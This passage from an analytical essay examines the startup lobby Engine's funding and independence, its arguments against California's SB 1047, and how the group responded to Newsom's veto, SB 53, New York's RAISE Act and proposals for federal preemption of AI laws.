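The Campaign also had a conflict of interest, because it received major funding from Oracle, which was fighting a long lawsuit against Google over the Android operating system, according to The Intercept's *An Advocacy Group for Startups Is Funded by Google and Run by Ex-Googlers*. An Oracle executive denied any involvement in the report and said the company had not known that Engine existed. This is a little surprising, because the report mentions that Engine had filed a brief in Oracle's case against Google. But much of the report's evidence came from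 emails, tax filings and Google's own disclosures, which readers could assess without trusting the Campaign or its funders.

Engine told The Intercept that Slater had helped to get it started but was not a founder and never had a formal role. Its executive director at the time, Evan Engstrom, said it based its decisions on what startups needed, not on its funders' positions. Engine named other funders, including Apple, Facebook, T-Mobile and the Koch and Knight foundations, but would not give exact amounts or a complete list. Facebook, now Meta, later had the most to gain from Engine's argument about open models, though being named as a funder in 2018 does not show that it still funded Engine in 2024.

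Engine's main example of its independence was the 2014 debate over net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. Engine wanted the government to regulate broadband under Title II of the Communications Act, which would have given it strong legal powers to enforce the principle. Google was quieter, and its trade association refused to endorse Title II, but the Campaign counted net neutrality as a goal that Engine and Google shared. Both descriptions can be right, because Engine went further than Google in a direction Google also favoured, which shows some independence but not opposition to a funder's interests.

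The Campaign's most serious evidence concerned competition policy, where startups' interests often conflict with Google's. The Campaign found that Engine had opposed the merger of Comcast and Time Warner and written about Facebook's purchase of Instagram, but had published nothing about Google's market dominance or its purchases of Waze and Nest. Funding could explain this pattern, and so could a small staff choosing other priorities. Startups can also benefit when large companies are free to buy them, because many founders and investors make their money from a sale.

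### What the funding can show

Google's funding does not make Engine's arguments about SB 1047 wrong. The bill's text determines whether a fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative and whether cheaper computing would have brought startups under the bill. The funding also does not show that Google shaped Engine's position, because companies often give to groups that already agree with them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that Google had also supported in the past, told the Assembly in June that it would support SB 1047 if the Legislature amended it.

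Funding matters more for claims that readers have to take on trust, such as Engine's claim to be reporting what startups wanted. It could also have affected which issues Engine raised. The best place to look for that influence is where SB 1047 would have helped startups at the expense of companies like Google.

CalCompute is one such case, and it counts in Engine's favour. Engine supported the idea of a public computing cluster even though it would have given some of Google's potential cloud customers an alternative.

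Engine's record on the June rules on uniform pricing is less favourable. It did not praise them, although they might have protected startups that depend on a large developer's model. But uniform prices could also have ended the discounts that some startups negotiate, so Engine may have had a reason unrelated to Google to dislike the rules.

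## The veto, Engine's response and the laws that followed

### Newsom's reasons

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's use of computing power and cost to choose which models to regulate. He thought smaller, specialised models might be "equally or even more dangerous", so a law limited to the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a system, such as whether it made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them.

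The complaint about basic functions is a weak objection to SB 1047. The bill regulated the model itself because a model that drafts emails might also help someone build a weapon, and a developer cannot test for that by looking only at high-risk customers. The point about smaller models is stronger, but acting on it would have meant regulating many more companies.

Despite his veto, Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and he wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted". He added that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did not act, provided it was based on evidence. He also noted that he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the previous 30 days.

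### How Engine read the veto

Engine's *Startup News Digest 10/04/24* (2024) reported that startups were "breathing a sigh of relief" and called the bill a lesson in "regulatory ideas to avoid". Engine criticized the bill's ex-ante rules, which apply before any harm occurs, and repeated its argument about open models. It quoted Newsom's remark about "the most basic functions" as a response to the bill's overbreadth.

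The quotation does not quite match Engine's argument, because Newsom objected that the bill treated all uses of a large model alike, while Engine objected to its effects on companies that build on such models. Engine also left out Newsom's point about smaller models, which was that the bill covered too little.

Engine and Newsom agreed more about what was wrong with SB 1047 than about what should replace it. Both thought the law should look at how people use AI. Engine's August letter had recommended rules for "high-risk applications", and Newsom also worried about holding back innovation. But the law firm Covington & Burling likened Newsom's approach to Colorado's AI law, which Engine had criticised for its cost to startups. In September 2025, California's privacy agency finalised rules on automated decisions in areas such as lending, housing and employment. Engine objected that these rules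 covered many startups' products and would cost startups tens of thousands of dollars.

Newsom's veto message did not mention startups, open models or liability for modified copies, which were the core of Engine's case. It also did not discuss whether regulators might lower the thresholds.

Newsom contradicted Engine on two points. He was concerned about small models, which are the kind startups usually train when they train their own, so his reasoning could have justified the direct regulation of startups that Engine feared. He was also open to a California-only law, although Engine objected to a patchwork of state rules. In addition, he disagreed with "those who say there's no problem here to solve", which came close to answering the joint letter's claim that the harms were "entirely theoretical".

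### Whether Engine influenced the decision

There is no direct evidence that Engine changed Newsom's mind. He did not mention the group in his veto message, and Engine did not claim credit in its newsletter.

On 17 September, twelve days before the veto, Newsom told a conference in San Francisco, "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that," according to Bloomberg's *Newsom says he's concerned about chilling effect of AI bill* (2024). Covington & Burling also quoted his concern about a chilling effect "particularly in the open source community". This suggests he had heard Engine's strongest argument and took it seriously, even though he left it out of the veto message.

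But Newsom could have heard the argument about open models from many people. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) described an "intense lobbying campaign" by the technology industry. Roll Call reported that members of Congress had written to Newsom about the bill's likely effect on open source software, and Mark Surman of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, complained that the bill made creators responsible for "the whole chain of innovation". The joint letter to Newsom that Engine signed did not mention open models, so he probably got the argument from someone else.

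A year later, Engine's *How 2025 state legislative sessions grew the AI patchwork* (2025) said that Newsom had vetoed the bill "over these concerns", referring to the loss of open models and the effects on startups. His conference remarks partly support this, but his official reasons do not. The post also said that SB 1047 required a safety determination "at the outset", though the Assembly had removed that requirement more than a year earlier.

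### What Engine proposed instead

In its October newsletter, Engine asked policymakers to expand the pool of AI talent, write voluntary guidance on responsible development, and give startups computing power and data. It wanted these resources to reach founders through places they already went for help, such as local incubators, accelerators and co-working spaces.

As an alternative to SB 1047, though, Engine's agenda did not address the safety of the largest models, which the bill was meant to improve. Developers could ignore voluntary guidance without penalty, and more talent and computing power for startups would not make those models safer. A state could have adopted both SB 1047 and all of Engine's proposals.

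### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts on frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI models. The group published its final report in June 2025, and Wiener wrote much of its advice into a new bill, SB 53. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, and the new law took effect in January 2026.

SB 53 is mainly a transparency law. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the nearly final bill, called it "much narrower than its predecessor". The law applies to any "frontier developer" that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, but the heavier duties apply only if the company and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

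These large developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model. Smaller frontier developers need only publish a short report on each new model, with basics such as its release date, intended uses and any restrictions. Developers of either size must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

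The table compares SB 53 with the final text of SB 1047 on the provisions that matter most to Engine's argument.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue cut-off for the heavier duties | None | $500 million a year |
| Modified copies made by others | Developer must take reasonable care over the risks | No duty of care; large developers must explain how they handle catastrophic risks |
| Release of a risky model | Banned if an unreasonable risk remains | No ban |
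| Changes to the thresholds | State agency could reset the computing thresholds from 2027 | Only the Legislature, with yearly advice from a state department |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of the cost of training computing, or 30 percent for later violations | $1 million |

The revenue cut-off addresses Engine's warning about "regulatory moats". Under SB 1047, a young company that spent $139 million on computing for its first large model would have had the same duties as Google. Under SB 53, such a company has the lighter set of duties until its revenue passes $500 million, unless it has a large affiliate.

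The cut-off does not help startups that depend on other companies' models, because Google, Meta and OpenAI are all above it. For those startups, the important change is that SB 53 does not make developers liable for what others do with a model. If a stranger removes an open model's safeguards and causes a disaster, the developer has not broken SB 53 by failing to prevent it. The developer could still be penalised for misleading the public about the risks or, if it is a large developer, for not following its own framework, but it can meet those obligations without controlling every copy of the model.

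In one respect SB 53 covers more companies than SB 1047 would have, because it has no cost threshold. In the earlier example with computing at $1 per chip-hour, SB 1047 would have exempted a training run just over 10^26 operations, but SB 53 would cover it. Engine's argument that cheaper computing would bring smaller companies under the law applies better to SB 53 than to SB 1047, although most of those companies would only have the lighter duties.

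Newsom's signing of SB 53 also casts some doubt on his stated reasons for the veto. The new law still selects models by computing power and leaves out small ones, regardless of whether a customer uses a model for something risky. The California Governor's Office (2025) repeated a figure from the veto message, that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Perhaps the burden of SB 1047's duties had troubled him more than he said, which would put him closer to Engine. But he had also asked for evidence before the state acted, and by 2025 he had the experts' report.

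Engine called SB 53 a "dialed-back version" of SB 1047 that would add cost and uncertainty, though less than the earlier bill, but it didn't estimate the cost. It also wrote, incorrectly, that developers would have to share their safety plans every three months. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a quarterly summary of any assessment of risks from their internal use of their models, and they can propose a different schedule. The Assembly committee's summary of the bill's opponents named Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, both co-signers of the 2024 letter to Newsom, but not Engine.

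The American Innovators Network, another startup lobby, was more critical. In *"Little Tech" Responds to Governor Newsom Signing SB 53 Into Law* (2025), its director warned that regulating models would lead to "50-state compliance regimes" and hurt small technology companies. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* suggested that startups might voluntarily adopt the law's safety practices because customers, investors and buyers would come to expect them.

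### Why SB 53 is not a test of SB 1047

SB 53 left out the most important part of SB 1047's approach, the liability that Engine expected to discourage developers from releasing open models. The effects of SB 53 therefore can't settle whether Engine was right about SB 1047. If developers keep releasing open models, supporters of SB 1047 may argue that Engine's fears were exaggerated, but Engine can reply that the liability was missing. If developers release fewer, Engine can't simply blame SB 1047's approach, and the reason could be competition, the cost of training or a change in business strategy.

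Comparing states would not solve this problem, because developers generally offer the same models across the country. A startup in a state without a frontier AI law has much the same choice of models as one in California.

SB 53 can show what it costs developers to write safety frameworks and report incidents, which SB 1047 would also have required in some form. If those tasks alone raised the price of using models, Engine's case against SB 1047 would be stronger; otherwise, it would depend more on the provisions that SB 53 dropped. Engine's *AI policy impacts startup competitiveness*, published in early 2026, singled out audits and poorly designed liability rules as the most likely to affect the cost and availability of models. An Illinois law will require audits from 2028, which may provide some evidence about the effects of SB 1047's audit requirement.

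### New York's RAISE Act

Engine took a harder line on New York's RAISE Act, which would require developers of powerful models to write safety plans and report incidents. On 12 May 2025, it and eight others signed the R Street Institute's letter to the state's legislative leaders, *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025). Four of the groups had also signed the 2024 letter to Newsom.

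The signers objected to yearly audits and to making developers liable when third parties misuse their models or applications built on them. They compared such liability to "holding a car manufacturer responsible for every accident on the road". But carmakers are liable for dangerous designs, so the comparison supports some responsibility for developers as well as a limit on it.

This letter discussed startups, unlike the one to Newsom. The signers warned that the bill would burden "upstart model developers" and gave examples of New York startups working on drug discovery, education and city planning. But they did not say whether any of these startups trained models large enough for the bill to cover.

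In August, Engine asked Governor Kathy Hochul to veto the bill. Engine's *Startup News Digest 08/15/25* (2025) gave the same reason Engine had given against SB 1047, that liability for users' behaviour would reduce the supply of models.

Hochul chose to rewrite the bill along the lines of SB 53, as AI companies and startups had urged, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Engine's *Startup News Digest 12/12/25* (2025) welcomed the change because matching laws would help avoid a "fractured landscape". Hochul signed the act on 19 December (New York Law Journal, 2025).

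Engine was less pleased six months later, after Illinois had passed its own version. Its *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) warned that the shared template "should worry everyone else" apart from the largest developers, because it would still affect startups that build on their models. Similar laws in several states reduce the patchwork problem, so Engine was returning to its argument about indirect costs. But the template had dropped SB 1047's liability for misuse, which had been the strongest basis for that argument. That left only the possibility that developers would pass on the cost of reports and, in Illinois, audits.

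### Federal preemption and AB 412

Engine prefers federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state ones, to a patchwork of state laws. In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws but dropped it, and a later attempt to add preemption to the annual defence bill also failed. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. Engine responded cautiously, repeating that startups needed clear and consistent federal obligations.

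Engine was more enthusiastic about the White House's proposals to Congress in March 2026. Its *Digesting Trump's AI wishlist for Congress* called preemption "a key priority for startups". Engine particularly liked a proposal to stop states from penalising developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. A federal law of that kind could block much of what Engine had opposed in SB 1047. Engine thought preemption would probably have to come with a "robust—but balanced" set of federal rules.

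Engine has also opposed AB 412, a California bill that would require developers to record the copyrighted works used to train their generative models. Its main concern here is the duties the bill would place on startups themselves. Training data comes from many sources, and the Copyright Office has no automated way to search its registrations, so a small company could struggle to compile the records. Engine's *Startup News Digest 06/26/26* (2026) also warned that lawsuits from copyright holders could bring "ruinous" legal costs. This argument is more direct than the one against SB 1047 because it does not depend on how Google or Meta would react.

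However, a single national policy would not necessarily protect startups' access to models. In its *Startup News Digest 07/31/26* (2026), Engine complained about federal export controls affecting Anthropic's models and a renewed debate over restricting Chinese open models. It argued that startups could not plan without knowing whether the models they relied on would remain available.
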